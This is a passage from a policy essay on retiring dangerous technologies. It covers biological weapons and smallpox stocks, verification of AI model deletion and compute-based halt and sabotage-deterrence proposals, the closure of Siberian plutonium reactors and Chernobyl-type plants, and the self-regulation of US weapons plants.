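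The American shutdown was less complete than Nixon's announcement suggested. In February 1970 he extended it to toxins, which are poisons that living organisms produce, and the Defense Department drew up plans to destroy its stocks, including more than 200 pounds of anthrax. But in 1975 a Senate committee found that the CIA had violated the ban by keeping a small store of smallpox virus, botulism bacteria and 100 grams of anthrax. Nixon's order also permitted whatever work on offensive uses was needed to develop defences. Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* provided for a yearly review of the research, but the review was internal, so it could not reassure a foreign government.

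### What the Soviet Union did

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the possession of biological weapons but allows defensive research, and it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through a network of institutes that appeared to be civilian.

Soviet officials suspected that the United States had never ended its biological weapons programme. Wampler suggests that the revelations about the CIA's store probably helped to motivate the Soviet programme, along with the latitude in American defensive research and a retired American general's earlier remarks about spraying bacteria over the Soviet Union. The revelations cannot explain how the Soviet expansion began, because the expansion was under way before the Senate committee reported in 1975, but they may have helped Soviet officials to justify continuing.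 The United States had largely shut its programme down, but the CIA's failure to destroy a few containers made the shutdown less credible.

An accident exposed the Soviet programme. In early April 1979, workers at Compound 19, a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk, removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, the machines ran for several hours and blew anthrax spores over a nearby ceramics plant and part of the city. Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses estimated about 105 deaths. The true number is unknown because the KGB, the Soviet security service, reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

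Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. US intelligence analysts did not recognise the accident until reports of an outbreak reached the West. They then reviewed satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979. According to the National Security Archive, they found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. The evidence was suggestive, but Moscow could deny it. Documents that Hoffman (2010) published show that Soviet leaders debated in the last years of the Cold War how to keep the weapons programme hidden while the United States and Britain protested.

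President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak had a military origin. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city, and livestock had died further south. Spores carried on the wind would produce this pattern, unlike bad meat. Inspectors might have settled the question in weeks, but it took fifteen years, the end of the Soviet Union and access to the city.

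The United States did not resume its own offensive programme when it learned of the Soviet one, which is consistent with its 1969 judgement that it could do without biological weapons even if others had them. But that judgement concerned American security, and the Soviet programme harmed Soviet citizens. The council's staff had also written that no nation was known to regard biological warfare as important to its security, which was either already wrong or soon became wrong.

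In 2001 the United States rejected a protocol that would have added monitoring to the Biological Weapons Convention. The George W. Bush administration doubted that the measures could catch a violator and feared that they would expose American defensive research and companies' trade secrets. These objections match the two limits in Coe and Vaynman's model, that inspections may reveal too little to detect cheating or too much to be safe. The equipment for growing a vaccine can also grow a weapon, so stricter inspections would have had to reach deeper into laboratories and drug factories.

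### The last stocks of smallpox

The United States and Russia hold the last declared stocks of the smallpox virus, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and at Vector, a research centre in Siberia. Neither country describes its stocks as weapons. In 1978, the virus killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated two years later. Other countries destroyed their samples or handed them over.

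In 1996 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, recommended that both laboratories destroy the virus on 30 June 1999. Shortly before that date, it postponed destruction until 2002 at the latest. In 2002 it allowed the laboratories to keep the virus for research without a fixed deadline. It reaffirmed the goal of destruction in 2007 and 2011 and returned to the subject in 2014, 2016 and 2019, but by the mid-2020s it had still not set a new date.

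Supporters of destroying the remaining smallpox stocks point out that routine vaccination ended decades ago, so a leak would reach a population with little immunity. They think little of the remaining research justifies the risk, because smallpox vaccines use a related virus and scientists have recorded the full genetic sequence of smallpox. Some governments also object to two countries keeping a virus that everyone else gave up.

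Those who want to keep the stocks argue that researchers need live virus to test drugs and vaccines in case an outbreak starts from samples that nobody has declared. This concern is plausible, because the CIA's illegal store contained smallpox, and in 2014 workers found forgotten vials of the virus in a storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health near Washington. A Canadian team has also built horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. Those who favor keeping the stocks take this to mean that smallpox could return even after both stocks were gone. Their opponents reply that if scientists can rebuild the virus when they need it, they have less reason to store it now.

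If the possibility of hidden samples were enough to justify keeping the declared stocks, the United States and Russia could never safely destroy them, because nobody can search every freezer in the world to show that no others exist. The case for some further research may be sound, and supporters of retention would strengthen their argument by naming the drug or test that still needs live virus and accepting destruction once the work is done.

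### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

A trained AI model is harder to account for than a virus. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to advanced AI development, describes verifiable deletion of model weights as "an unsolved problem". A government could erase every copy it had and still be unable to convince a rival that it had done so.

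Size is part of the difficulty, because the weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Training also routinely produces copies, since engineers run many instances of the model on different chips and save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights, throughout the process. An inspector who arrived at the end would have to account for every copy.

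Tamper-proof records of every copy would help prove that a model had been deleted, but they would not be enough. Someone with access to the hardware might recover the weights through a side-channel attack, which reads secrets from physical traces such as a chip's power use. Barnett notes that the developer would find this far easier than an outside thief, and under an arms agreement the developer is the party inspectors have most reason to doubt. A spy or employee might also have copied the weights before any monitoring began, in which case even an honest government could not promise that the model was gone.

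A hidden copy of a model is worth less than one deployed openly, because using it across an army or an economy would take data centres that are hard to conceal. It also falls behind as the technology advances. But if all states stopped developing better models, the hidden copy would keep its value, so a halt would increase the reward for hiding one.

Inspectors could watch for use of the model instead of looking for its files, but running a model is harder to detect than training one. Barnett says training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. Once a dangerous model exists, monitors would have to cover clusters that small as well as the largest data centres. This is the main reason Barnett wants governments to prevent anyone from training such models.

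### A halt that each side can check

Barnett describes a halt adapted from a 2025 draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues. Governments would prohibit any training run above a set amount of computing. They would gather all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory, so that none went elsewhere. Devices in the data centres would check that nobody was using the chips for prohibited training. The agreement would also restrict research into making training more efficient or spreading it across many small sites. People could keep using existing models, which would preserve most of the economic benefit and make the halt easier to accept.

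Chips are easier to inspect than model weights. Few factories make the most advanced chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Rivals could check some of each other's claims against satellite images, power supplies and shipping records, without entering a building. If states did not trust the monitoring devices, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that the chips had no power, though nobody could then use them.

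The plan has serious weaknesses, several of which Barnett acknowledges:

- Better methods keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, by estimates that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the lowest rate, a training run that needs 27,000 chips now would need 1,000 in three years. The limit would have to keep falling, and monitors would have to look for ever smaller clusters.
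- Research is hard to police. Barnett suggests tracking the relatively few people who can advance the field and interviewing them regularly, but that would achieve much less once AI systems can do the research themselves.
- Smuggled chips leave no formal record, and states that expect a halt have a reason to stockpile chips beforehand.
- The plan permits the use of existing models on the assumption that they are not catastrophically dangerous. If that is wrong, or becomes wrong as people find new uses for them, governments would have to monitor the running of models after all.

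Military data centres raise the same problem as Saddam's palaces. Letting foreign inspectors count the chips in one may also reveal how a state plans its operations or breaks codes, but keeping them out leaves a place where banned training could continue. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The treaties show that enemies can agree to inspections, but they are a weaker guide to what inspectors would look for in a data centre, because missiles and bombers are much easier to identify than the purpose of a calculation.

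A rough AI equivalent of the missile factory's sensor would be a device that reports whether a chip is training a model without revealing the data or code. Barnett says such devices need to advance beyond prototypes, and they would have to withstand attack by the government that owns the building. The halt depends more on progress with these devices than on any other part of the plan, because a reliable one would let military sites take part without exposing their secrets.

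### Deterring a rival's project by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) assume in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will treat advanced AI as a means to dominance and will not simply pause. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction and concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

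Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing toward superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it can control the system. If it loses control, everyone may suffer, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before it is finished, by secretly corrupting a training run, attacking the computers in the data centre or, in the extreme, bombing it. Each state knows this and holds back. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading AI powers are already in this position, because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

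Threatening sabotage is attractive because it requires no treaty and little trust. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, sabotage is one of the costly actions a state takes when it cannot get an agreement it can check. But the threat alone could lower the chance that a rival gets ahead, and so make a government less afraid to slow its own work.

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, which a government can usually recognise. Sabotage would have to respond to a research project that grows gradually, and nobody knows at what point it becomes intolerable. A government may attack a rival over ordinary research if it acts too early, or find that the model already exists if it waits too long. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise part of this problem, listing setting thresholds and surveilling rival projects among the hard problems that have no purely technical solution.

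An attack on a data centre could also start the war that the threat was meant to prevent. One proposal is for states to agree in advance on clear steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. Letting rivals see more brings back the problem of inspection in a worse form, because a rival needs the same information to sabotage a data centre as to be reassured about it. The threat therefore gives states a reason to hide their most important projects underground or inside military bases.

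The historical evidence for relying on such threats is limited. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. An equally powerful rival may not take seriously a threat that the United States declined to carry out against a much weaker state.

The two proposals are more alike than their tone suggests. Barnett accepts that a halt would need credible punishment for violators, in extreme cases by military force, and Hendrycks and colleagues want the openness that a halt would require. They differ on whether force backs up an agreement or replaces one. Sabotage works best against a model that is still in training. Once a rival has finished its model and copied the weights, destroying the data centre does not destroy the model. A government deciding whether to retire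 its own model would still have to assume that the rival could run its model somewhere else.

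## When people depend on what the system supplies

In the early 1990s Russia's Defence Ministry stopped buying plutonium from three ageing reactors in Siberia, according to The Moscow Times' *Plutonium Reactor Is Closed*. Russia already had far more plutonium than it needed, and President Yeltsin announced in January 1992 that the reactors would close by 2000. The United States also wanted them closed, so fear of a rival didn't stand in the way. Two of the reactors still ran until 2008 and the third until 2010, making more weapon-grade plutonium every year, because they also supplied heat and electricity to nearby cities.

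When a system supplies something people need every day, closing it hurts them at once, while the accident that officials fear may never happen. This suggests that such a system closes when a substitute arrives, no matter how long experts have known about the danger. The Siberian reactors fit this rule well, but three nuclear power plants, at Chernobyl in Ukraine, Ignalina in Lithuania and Metsamor in Armenia, fit it less well.

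### Reactors that heated cities

The Soviet Union built 13 reactors to make plutonium for weapons, and Russia had shut ten of them by 1992. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, describes the three still running. Two were at Seversk, near Tomsk, and one was at Zheleznogorsk, near Krasnoyarsk. The Seversk reactors supplied about 70 percent of their city's heat and electricity and also sold some to Tomsk. The Zheleznogorsk reactor supplied 60 percent of its city's heat and 98 percent of its electricity. Nearly 300,000 people depended on the three reactors, in a region where winter temperatures can fall to −40 degrees.

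The operators could not produce the heat without also producing plutonium. *Saga of the Siberian Plutonium-Production Reactors*, by von Hippel and Bunn, two former White House science advisers, explains that the reason was the fuel. Soviet engineers had designed it, uranium metal in a thin aluminium casing, to spend a few months in the reactor and then dissolve easily in acid so that a chemical plant could extract the plutonium. After a year or so in a storage pond, the casing begins to leak and the uranium corrodes, and corroded fuel of this kind has caught fire on contact with air. Russia therefore kept processing the used fuel, although it had no use for the plutonium.

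Together, the three reactors produced up to 1.2 tonnes of plutonium a year, enough for about 300 weapons by GAO's estimate. They produced 18 tonnes in total from 1994 onwards, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia no longer produces weapon materials* (2010). Russia stored this plutonium and did not use it in weapons, but a thief or a later government might have done so.

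The other danger was an accident. American and Russian experts told GAO that these reactors were among the most unsafe in the world. Soviet engineers had based the Chernobyl reactors on them, and the two designs shared serious faults. Losing the cooling water could speed up the nuclear reaction instead of stopping it. If more than a few of the 2,700 fuel channels broke, steam could blow off the reactor's 2,000-ton lid and scatter much of the radioactive core. The reactors had no containment building to hold in the radioactivity and no emergency cooling system.

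One of the Seversk reactors had at least three serious accidents. A cooling pipe burst in 1966 and released contamination, part of the core later melted, and in 1999 spent fuel shot out onto the top of the reactor. By then all three reactors had been running for over 30 years, although their operators said they were designed to last 20.

Russia's nuclear regulator knew all this. One of its senior officials, Alexander Dmitriev, had once been in charge of the Seversk reactors, and he made the operators keep all three below 80 percent of their earlier power. But the regulator's staff told GAO that they would renew the operating licences every year unless a "calamity" occurred, because the cities needed heat.

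### Who would pay for the heat

The first plan to replace the reactors looked cheap. In 1993 Evgeny Velikhov, the director of a leading Russian nuclear institute, suggested using gas turbines from a factory that made jet engines for bombers. The factory's managers thought they could retool it for about $25 million, and Velikhov expected Gazprom, the national gas company, to pay for installing the turbines. In June 1994 US Vice President Al Gore and Russian Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed an agreement to shut the reactors by 2000. The United States promised to help identify other sources of energy, but not to pay for them.

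Three months earlier, Gazprom had made clear that it expected the United States to pay for both the turbines and new pipelines, which would cost about $360 million. Zheleznogorsk also needed a coal plant, which brought the total to almost $700 million, and later estimates reached $1 billion. The agreement never took effect, because the two governments could not settle who would pay. Von Hippel and Bunn report that Russia dragged out the talks on monitoring its plutonium so that the agreement could not begin until someone had arranged replacement energy.

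The two governments then tried to keep the reactors and remove the plutonium. In a new 1997 agreement, they planned to refit the cores for a more durable fuel, which Russia could store without processing. The refit would cost an estimated $160 million, and each side would pay half. Some American officials disliked sharing responsibility for reactors this unsafe, but $80 million was much easier to find than $1 billion.

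The refit soon ran into trouble:

- The designers chose weapon-grade uranium for the new fuel. Von Hippel and Bunn considered this worse than the original problem, because terrorists could make a bomb from such uranium more easily than from plutonium, and trucks or trains would have had to carry hundreds of thousands of pocket-sized pieces of it to the reactors each year. The project later switched to uranium unsuitable for weapons.
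- Dmitriev found that the new core would have intense hot spots, and he did not trust the safety analysis. The old cores kept running in the meantime. A regulator who blocked the change did not have to cut off anyone's heat, while one who blocked the existing reactors would have.
- The estimated total cost doubled, and after Russia's economy crashed in 1998 its government said it could not pay its half. The American share rose from $80 million to $335 million.

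In the winter of 1999–2000 Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, which owned the reactors, proposed going back to coal- and oil-fired plants, which it had opposed a few years before. Von Hippel and Bunn give a persuasive reason for the change. The United States was paying to stop plutonium production, and would have no further interest in Siberian heating once new fuel had done that. The ministry would then own reactors with perhaps a few years left to run and have no money to replace them.

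The US Congress made matters worse by barring the Pentagon from paying for fossil-fuel plants, though it could still pay to refit the reactors. The White House eventually moved the programme to the Department of Energy. In March 2003 the United States agreed to fund both replacement plants, and Russia agreed to close the Seversk reactors by the end of 2005 and the Zheleznogorsk reactor by the end of 2006. These dates were unrealistic, since the department expected to finish the plants in 2008 and 2011, and Russian officials said they would not close the reactors until the plants were finished.

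### Safer operation in the meantime

With years of construction ahead, the Department of Energy looked for ways to reduce the danger before the reactors closed. One option was to lengthen the summer maintenance shutdowns, when the cities needed little heat. Together with closing some reactors early, this could have cut plutonium production by up to a quarter. Managers at Zheleznogorsk told GAO that longer summer shutdowns would be easy to arrange. The ministry refused in November 2003, saying the effort would distract from closing the reactors for good.

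The department also offered $21 million for 28 safety projects, including new backup batteries, fire protection and better emergency cooling. It had turned down some Russian requests, such as improvements to the main cooling pipes, because they might have extended the reactors' lives. Repairs to a dangerous system that is due to close protect people while it runs, but they often weaken the case for closing it. The department tried to pay only for repairs that would make the reactors safer without giving Russia more reason to keep them running.

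Russia rejected this offer too, in February 2004, after the two sides failed to agree on how much personal information American workers would have to give Russian security officials. GAO concluded that Russia might not be committed to the programme's goals. The Energy and State Departments disagreed and blamed Russian worries about letting Americans into the reactors. Russia later shut all three reactors ahead of the revised schedule, which supports the departments' view of its commitment to closure. But GAO was right that people living nearby went without safety improvements that were already funded.

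### The closures of 2008 and 2010

At Seversk, contractors refurbished a coal-fired plant from the 1950s. By December 2007 it could replace enough of what the two reactors supplied for them to take turns running, which halved the city's plutonium output, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks. World Nuclear News' *One plutonium producer closed, another in June* reported that a new boiler replaced the heat from the first reactor around January 2008 and that the reactor closed on 20 April. The second closed in June. The Department of Energy's *FY 2011 Congressional Budget* says that both closed more than six months early, under a plan that tied each step of the shutdown to a stage of construction.

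The Zheleznogorsk reactor stopped at the end of May 2009, officially for maintenance. Its operators could restart it in September if the new coal plant was not ready, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2009), a website that follows the country's arsenal. The reactor closed for good on 15 April 2010, as the worst of the winter ended. The new plant was only partly built, but the city could do without the reactor through the summer while work continued.

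The two replacement plants cost roughly $1 billion, though no official final total is available. The Department of Energy said it committed $285 million to the Seversk plant. Fox News' *Russia Shuts Down Nuclear Reactor Producing Weapons-Grade Plutonium* reported $926 million for both plants. Interfax's *Russia closes last plutonium-producing reactor* reported $728 million for Zheleznogorsk alone, which would bring the total slightly above $1 billion. Either total is about twice the department's first estimate of $466 million. Most of the money was American, though Britain promised $20 million, according to NNSA, the Energy Department branch that ran the programme.

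GAO criticised the decision not to ask Russia for money, which left Russia with little reason to control costs. American officials had accepted this because they feared that waiting for Russian funds would delay the closures, and ending plutonium production mattered more to them than sharing the cost fairly.

Reactors with the same faults as Chernobyl's closed 22 to 24 years after the accident, but the first of them closed only about three months after the new boiler. This strongly supports the rule that reactors close once there is a substitute for what they supply. However, officials from the Russian ministry, the regulator and the institute that Velikhov had directed all told GAO that the reactors would have to close by 2010 anyway because of their age. Managers at Seversk thought repairs could keep theirs running until 2014. The American money may therefore have brought closure forward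 by only a few years, although someone would still have had to build the replacement plants.

### Why the delay was worse than the decision to keep running

Russia's decision to run the reactors through any particular winter is easy to defend. Suppose a winter without heat would do 1,000 units of harm, and the reactors have a 0.5 percent chance each year of an accident that would do 30,000 units. The expected harm from an accident is then 150 units a year, far below 1,000, so a government that counted all of the harm would still keep the reactors running.

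Now suppose a replacement plant costs 900. Ignoring interest and fuel, it pays for itself in six years by removing the risk of an accident. Officials who only compare running the reactors with closing them will make the right choice every autumn and still leave people exposed to the danger for decades longer than necessary. The decision to examine is therefore when to start building the replacement. These numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning applies to any system that provides an essential supply.

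Governments can also overestimate how large the substitute has to be. The Seversk reactors produced more than their city needed, and the plants the two governments agreed on in 2003 would supply less than the reactors had. Russian officials in both cities told GAO that this would be enough. The Moscow Center for Energy Efficiency had earlier studied demand in Zheleznogorsk and found that expanding the city's existing fossil-fuel plants might meet it without building a new plant. Russia subsidised heat and electricity so heavily that perhaps nobody had compared the cost of saving energy there with the cost of producing more.

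### Three nuclear power plants

One of the Chernobyl plant's four reactors exploded in April 1986. The Soviet government restarted two of the others before the end of that year and the third in 1987. A fire ended the use of one of these in 1991. Ukraine's parliament had voted to close the plant, but it reversed the decision in 1993 because the country was short of energy. In December 1995 Ukraine agreed with the G7 group of rich democracies and the European Commission to close the remaining two reactors by 2000, in return for roughly $2.3 billion in promised grants and loans. The last reactor shut on 15 December 2000.

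The Ignalina plant in Lithuania had two Chernobyl-type reactors, which produced more than 70 percent of the country's electricity. The European Union made their closure a condition of membership. Lithuania joined in 2004, closed the first reactor at the end of that year and the second at the end of 2009. In a 2008 referendum, nearly nine in ten voters voted to keep the second reactor running until the country had built a new nuclear plant. The result had no effect because turnout fell just short of the required half.

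Metsamor's two reactors are of a different Soviet design, but they also lack a full containment building, and they stand in an earthquake zone. An earthquake in December 1988 killed about 25,000 people elsewhere in Armenia. It did not damage the plant, but the Soviet government closed both reactors within a few months as a precaution. Armenia then became independent and went to war with Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. Azerbaijan and Turkey closed their borders with Armenia, and saboteurs repeatedly cut the gas pipeline through Georgia. For several winters, many households had electricity for only an hour or two a day. Armenia restarted one reactor in 1995, still runs it in 2026, and plans to continue until 2036.

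| Plant | Main hazard | Share of supply | Who paid for closure or replacement | Time from known danger to closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seversk and Zheleznogorsk | Chernobyl-type faults, no containment, old age | 60–70 percent of the cities' heat; 98 percent of Zheleznogorsk's electricity | Mostly the United States | 22 and 24 years |
| Chernobyl | Design faults that contributed to the 1986 explosion | About 5 percent of Ukraine's electricity at closure | Western grants and loans, and Ukraine | 14 years |
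| Ignalina | Chernobyl-type design without full containment | Over 70 percent of Lithuania's electricity | Mostly the EU, about €1.8 billion by 2020 | 18 and 23 years |
| Metsamor | Earthquakes, no full containment | About 30–40 percent of Armenia's electricity since the restart | No closure deal; Russia and Armenia paid for upgrades | Months in 1989, but one reactor restarted in 1995 and still runs |

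The first three rows start from the 1986 accident because it exposed the faults of the whole family of designs. The Siberian delay would be longer if counted from the burst pipe in 1966.

### Whether the substitute has to come first

The power plants show that a state can close a dangerous system before a purpose-built replacement is ready. Ukraine wanted to make up for Chernobyl by completing two half-built reactors elsewhere, but did not finish them until 2004. It relied on other power stations, which had spare capacity because Ukrainian industry had shrunk so much during the 1990s. Lithuania never built its new nuclear plant, and instead burned more gas and began importing most of its electricity.

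Armenia closed the plant because of the danger alone, and kept it closed until the country lost its other energy supplies. A substitute may therefore matter more for keeping a system closed than for closing it. Armenia's other supplies looked adequate in early 1989, when the country was still part of the Soviet grid and received gas by pipeline. Officials who judge a substitute only by its normal output may find that it fails in the first crisis.

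How easily a supply can be replaced also depends on its type. Lithuania could import electricity from several neighbours over existing lines, but hot water cools over long distances, so each Siberian city needed a heat source nearby. Software is easier to replace than either. The Pentagon moved most of its classified work from Claude to other models in about six months.

Four cases cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest that the discovery of danger prompts efforts to shut a technology down, while the arrival of a substitute helps determine when it closes. Western governments offered money to close reactors in Ukraine and Lithuania because of the Chernobyl accident, but the closure dates depended on alternative supplies and the terms of each deal.

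### Whether closure was a political price

Many Lithuanians thought that the EU had made them close Ignalina, a nuclear plant that was safe enough. After 1986, operators of Chernobyl-type reactors changed the fuel and control rods to make a runaway reaction much less likely. Ignalina also received extensive Western help with safety, particularly from Sweden. Russia still runs several reactors of the same type. If the danger had been intolerable, the argument goes, the EU would not have let Ignalina's second reactor run for more than five years after Lithuania joined. On this view, closure was simply a condition of membership, and it left Lithuania with higher electricity bills and greater dependence on Russian gas.

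The claim about politics is largely right. The closing dates came out of negotiations over membership, and no new safety finding explains why the second reactor was acceptable in December 2009 but not in January 2010. Ukraine's deadline of 2000 also came from a bargain.

The claim about safety is harder to settle. The upgrades dealt with some of the worst faults, but the operating record is too short to show that the upgraded reactors met the international goal for existing reactors, which is no more than one severe accident per 10,000 reactor-years. Operators have run reactors of this type for more than 400 reactor-years since 1986 without another disaster. If each reactor had a 0.5 percent chance of a disaster every year, fifty times the limit, there would still be about a 13 percent chance of a record that good. The upgrades also did much more to prevent an accident than to contain one,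 because nobody could realistically add a full containment building to a reactor that size.

The argument is even weaker for Siberia, where Russia turned down the American safety projects. Engineers who favoured refitting the cores believed the work might let the reactors run for up to 20 more years. Von Hippel and Bunn replied that even the improved reactors would never be remotely safe enough to operate in other countries.

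A political bargain to close a dangerous plant can also improve safety. Radioactive dust from Ignalina could have reached Latvia, Belarus, Poland and Sweden, whose people had no vote in Lithuania. By offering money and membership, the EU gave Lithuania a reason to act as if it counted the harm to them too. The same bargain can reward delay, because an owner who closes a dangerous plant early, at its own expense, can no longer bargain for anything in return.

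The offer also has to be large enough. In 1999 Armenia told the EU that it would close Metsamor by 2004, and the EU offered about €100 million towards closing and replacing it. Armenian officials said that replacing the plant would cost several times as much, and the reactor kept running past the deadline. The EU did not offer membership, which had persuaded Lithuania. Armenia's 2017 partnership agreement with the EU again calls for the plant to close but sets no date and accepts that the country needs new capacity to replace it.

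## Who is allowed to judge the danger

Russia's nuclear regulator knew how dangerous the Siberian reactors were but renewed their licences. The American plants that made nuclear weapons did not need a licence, and from the 1940s to the 1980s the agency that ran them also decided whether they were safe. The agency lost part of that power in court in 1984. By the end of 1989, the reactors that made plutonium and tritium for warheads and the factory that shaped the plutonium had all stopped operating.

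The order of events suggests that dangerous systems close once someone other than their owner can judge the danger. But the Cold War was ending in the same years and the United States had plenty of plutonium, so the plants might have closed anyway. Neither complication applies to the Navy's fuel depot at Red Hill in Hawaii, which closed decades later.

### How an operator becomes the only judge

The operator of a dangerous system holds nearly all the evidence about it. Its staff read the instruments, record the leaks and do the calculations, and outsiders learn what the operator tells them. A company that tests its own AI model is in the same position. At a weapons plant, waste records can reveal how much weapons material the plant makes, so officials have a real reason to classify them, but then people who live downstream can't check them. If the same agency is responsible for both output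 and safety, a manager who reports a serious fault may miss a production target while workers fix it.

In 1985 Energy Secretary John Herrington asked James Kane, a former Department of Energy official, to review the department's work on safety and the environment. Kane called that work a "disgrace", according to Gosling and Fehner, who wrote the department's own history of its waste problems. Senior managers ignored the safety staff until there was a crisis. Kane saw no sign that the plants were endangering the public, but warned that the department might not know if they were.

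An outsider who knows much less than the operator can still help. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant's staff notice 80 percent of serious faults and report half of those, and managers act on half of the reports. The plant then fixes 20 percent of its serious faults. If an inspector who can order repairs finds only 30 percent of all serious faults, but does so independently of the staff, the plant fixes 44 percent (1 − 0.8 × 0.7). An inspector who sees only what the managers choose to pass on may add nothing, so access to the site matters as much as expertise.

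Weapons agencies have had defensible reasons for judging their own plants. Few outsiders understand a plutonium reactor as well as the people who run it, and every inspector is another person who could leak a design. A state governor who opposed nuclear weapons might use a minor permit to close a plant that the national government thought it needed. These reasons justify choosing outside inspectors carefully and limiting what they can order, but they don't justify having none.

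### Self-regulation under the Atomic Energy Act

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let the Atomic Energy Commission both make weapons material and set the safety rules for making it. Congress broke up the commission in 1974, largely because critics did not trust one body to both promote and regulate nuclear power. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulating civilian reactors. The weapons plants went to a different agency and then, in 1977, to the new Department of Energy, which both ran and regulated them. The law still describes the energy secretary as the plants' "operator and regulator" (Sosson, 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*).

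Private contractors did most of the work. The department was the only federal agency exempt from the national workplace-safety regulator, according to High Country News' *Workers need protection*, which describes a study for Congress. The department and its contractors were supposed to enforce the regulator's standards themselves, but had long put production ahead of workers' safety.

### The waste law reaches a weapons plant

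The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 requires anyone who treats, stores or disposes of hazardous waste to hold a permit. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces it and can let states do so. The law covers federal sites, but the Atomic Energy Act overrides it where the two are inconsistent. The Department of Energy argued that this exception exempted the whole weapons complex, and the EPA at first agreed. The Defense Department, which also had secrets to protect, accepted that the law covered its own sites.

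In May 1983 the Department of Energy admitted that its Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had released two million pounds of mercury between 1950 and 1977. Y-12 had used the mercury to prepare lithium for hydrogen bombs. Two environmental groups, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF), sued the department, and Tennessee joined them. The department replied that only it could set waste standards for its plants, that states had no authority over them, and that complying with the waste law would force it to disclose weapons secrets.

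By then the EPA had new leaders, who no longer accepted the exemption. In early 1984 the two agencies agreed that the plants would follow some of the law's standards and admit EPA inspectors, but not state ones. The next day, government lawyers asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that the agreement had dealt with the complaint, but the court refused.

The government's own lawyers were also unconvinced that weapons plants were completely exempt. The Department of Justice's *Application of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (1984) concluded that the waste law generally applied to them. Particular rules could be set aside if, for example, following them would reveal secret data or prevent the Department of Energy from doing its authorised work. The opinion also set a limit that mattered later: a state could not close a plant, by refusing a permit or going to court, over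 a waste rule that conflicted with the Atomic Energy Act.

On 13 April 1984, in LEAF v. Hodel, Judge Robert Taylor ruled that Y-12 had to obey the waste law. The department had not shown that complying would reveal secrets. Taylor said the court could not assume it would, just as it could not assume that the law would force private companies to reveal trade secrets. The plant had also broken the clean-water law by discharging pollutants without a permit, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Legal Envtl. Assistance Found. v. Hodel* (1984). Taylor told the department to apply for a waste permit but did not fine it or stop production.

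The department did not appeal, but it argued that the waste law did not cover "mixed" waste, which is both chemically hazardous and radioactive. Later studies found that almost half of the waste streams at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, were mixed, as were two-thirds of those at Savannah River in South Carolina. In November 1985 the department wrote the exemption into its own regulations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the nation's governors and seventy members of Congress objected. The EPA meanwhile considered criminal action over Hanford's failure to monitor its groundwater as the law required. On 1 May 1987 the department conceded that the EPA and the states could regulate the chemical part of mixed waste.

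Taylor's ruling required the department to prove its claims of secrecy and gave outsiders a law they could enforce. It did not close any plants, but it made them more expensive to run. The department estimated that cleaning up past pollution and obeying the waste law at Oak Ridge alone would cost $500 million to $600 million by 1988.

### Outside reviews after Chernobyl

The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 drew attention to Hanford's N Reactor, which, like the Chernobyl reactor, used graphite to sustain its nuclear reaction and had no full containment building. The Department of Energy asked a panel led by the engineer Louis Roddis to review it. Energy Secretary John Herrington also asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to examine the department's reactors. The resulting National Research Council report, *Safety Issues at the Defense Production Reactors* (1987),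 covered the N Reactor and the three reactors still in use at Savannah River. It concluded that the department relied almost entirely on its contractors to find safety problems, and called for independent oversight.

The department stopped the N Reactor in January 1987 for safety improvements that it expected to take about six months, but never restarted it. Like the Siberian reactors, the N Reactor produced electricity as well as plutonium, but the Pacific Northwest had enough other power plants to manage without it.

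The Savannah River reactors mainly produced tritium, a radioactive gas that increases the power of a nuclear warhead. The Department of Energy had already limited them to about half their design power because it doubted their emergency cooling would be adequate in a serious accident. *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-reactor at Savannah River* (Peach, 1988), from the congressional audit office, describes what happened when the contractor, DuPont, restarted the P-reactor in August 1988.

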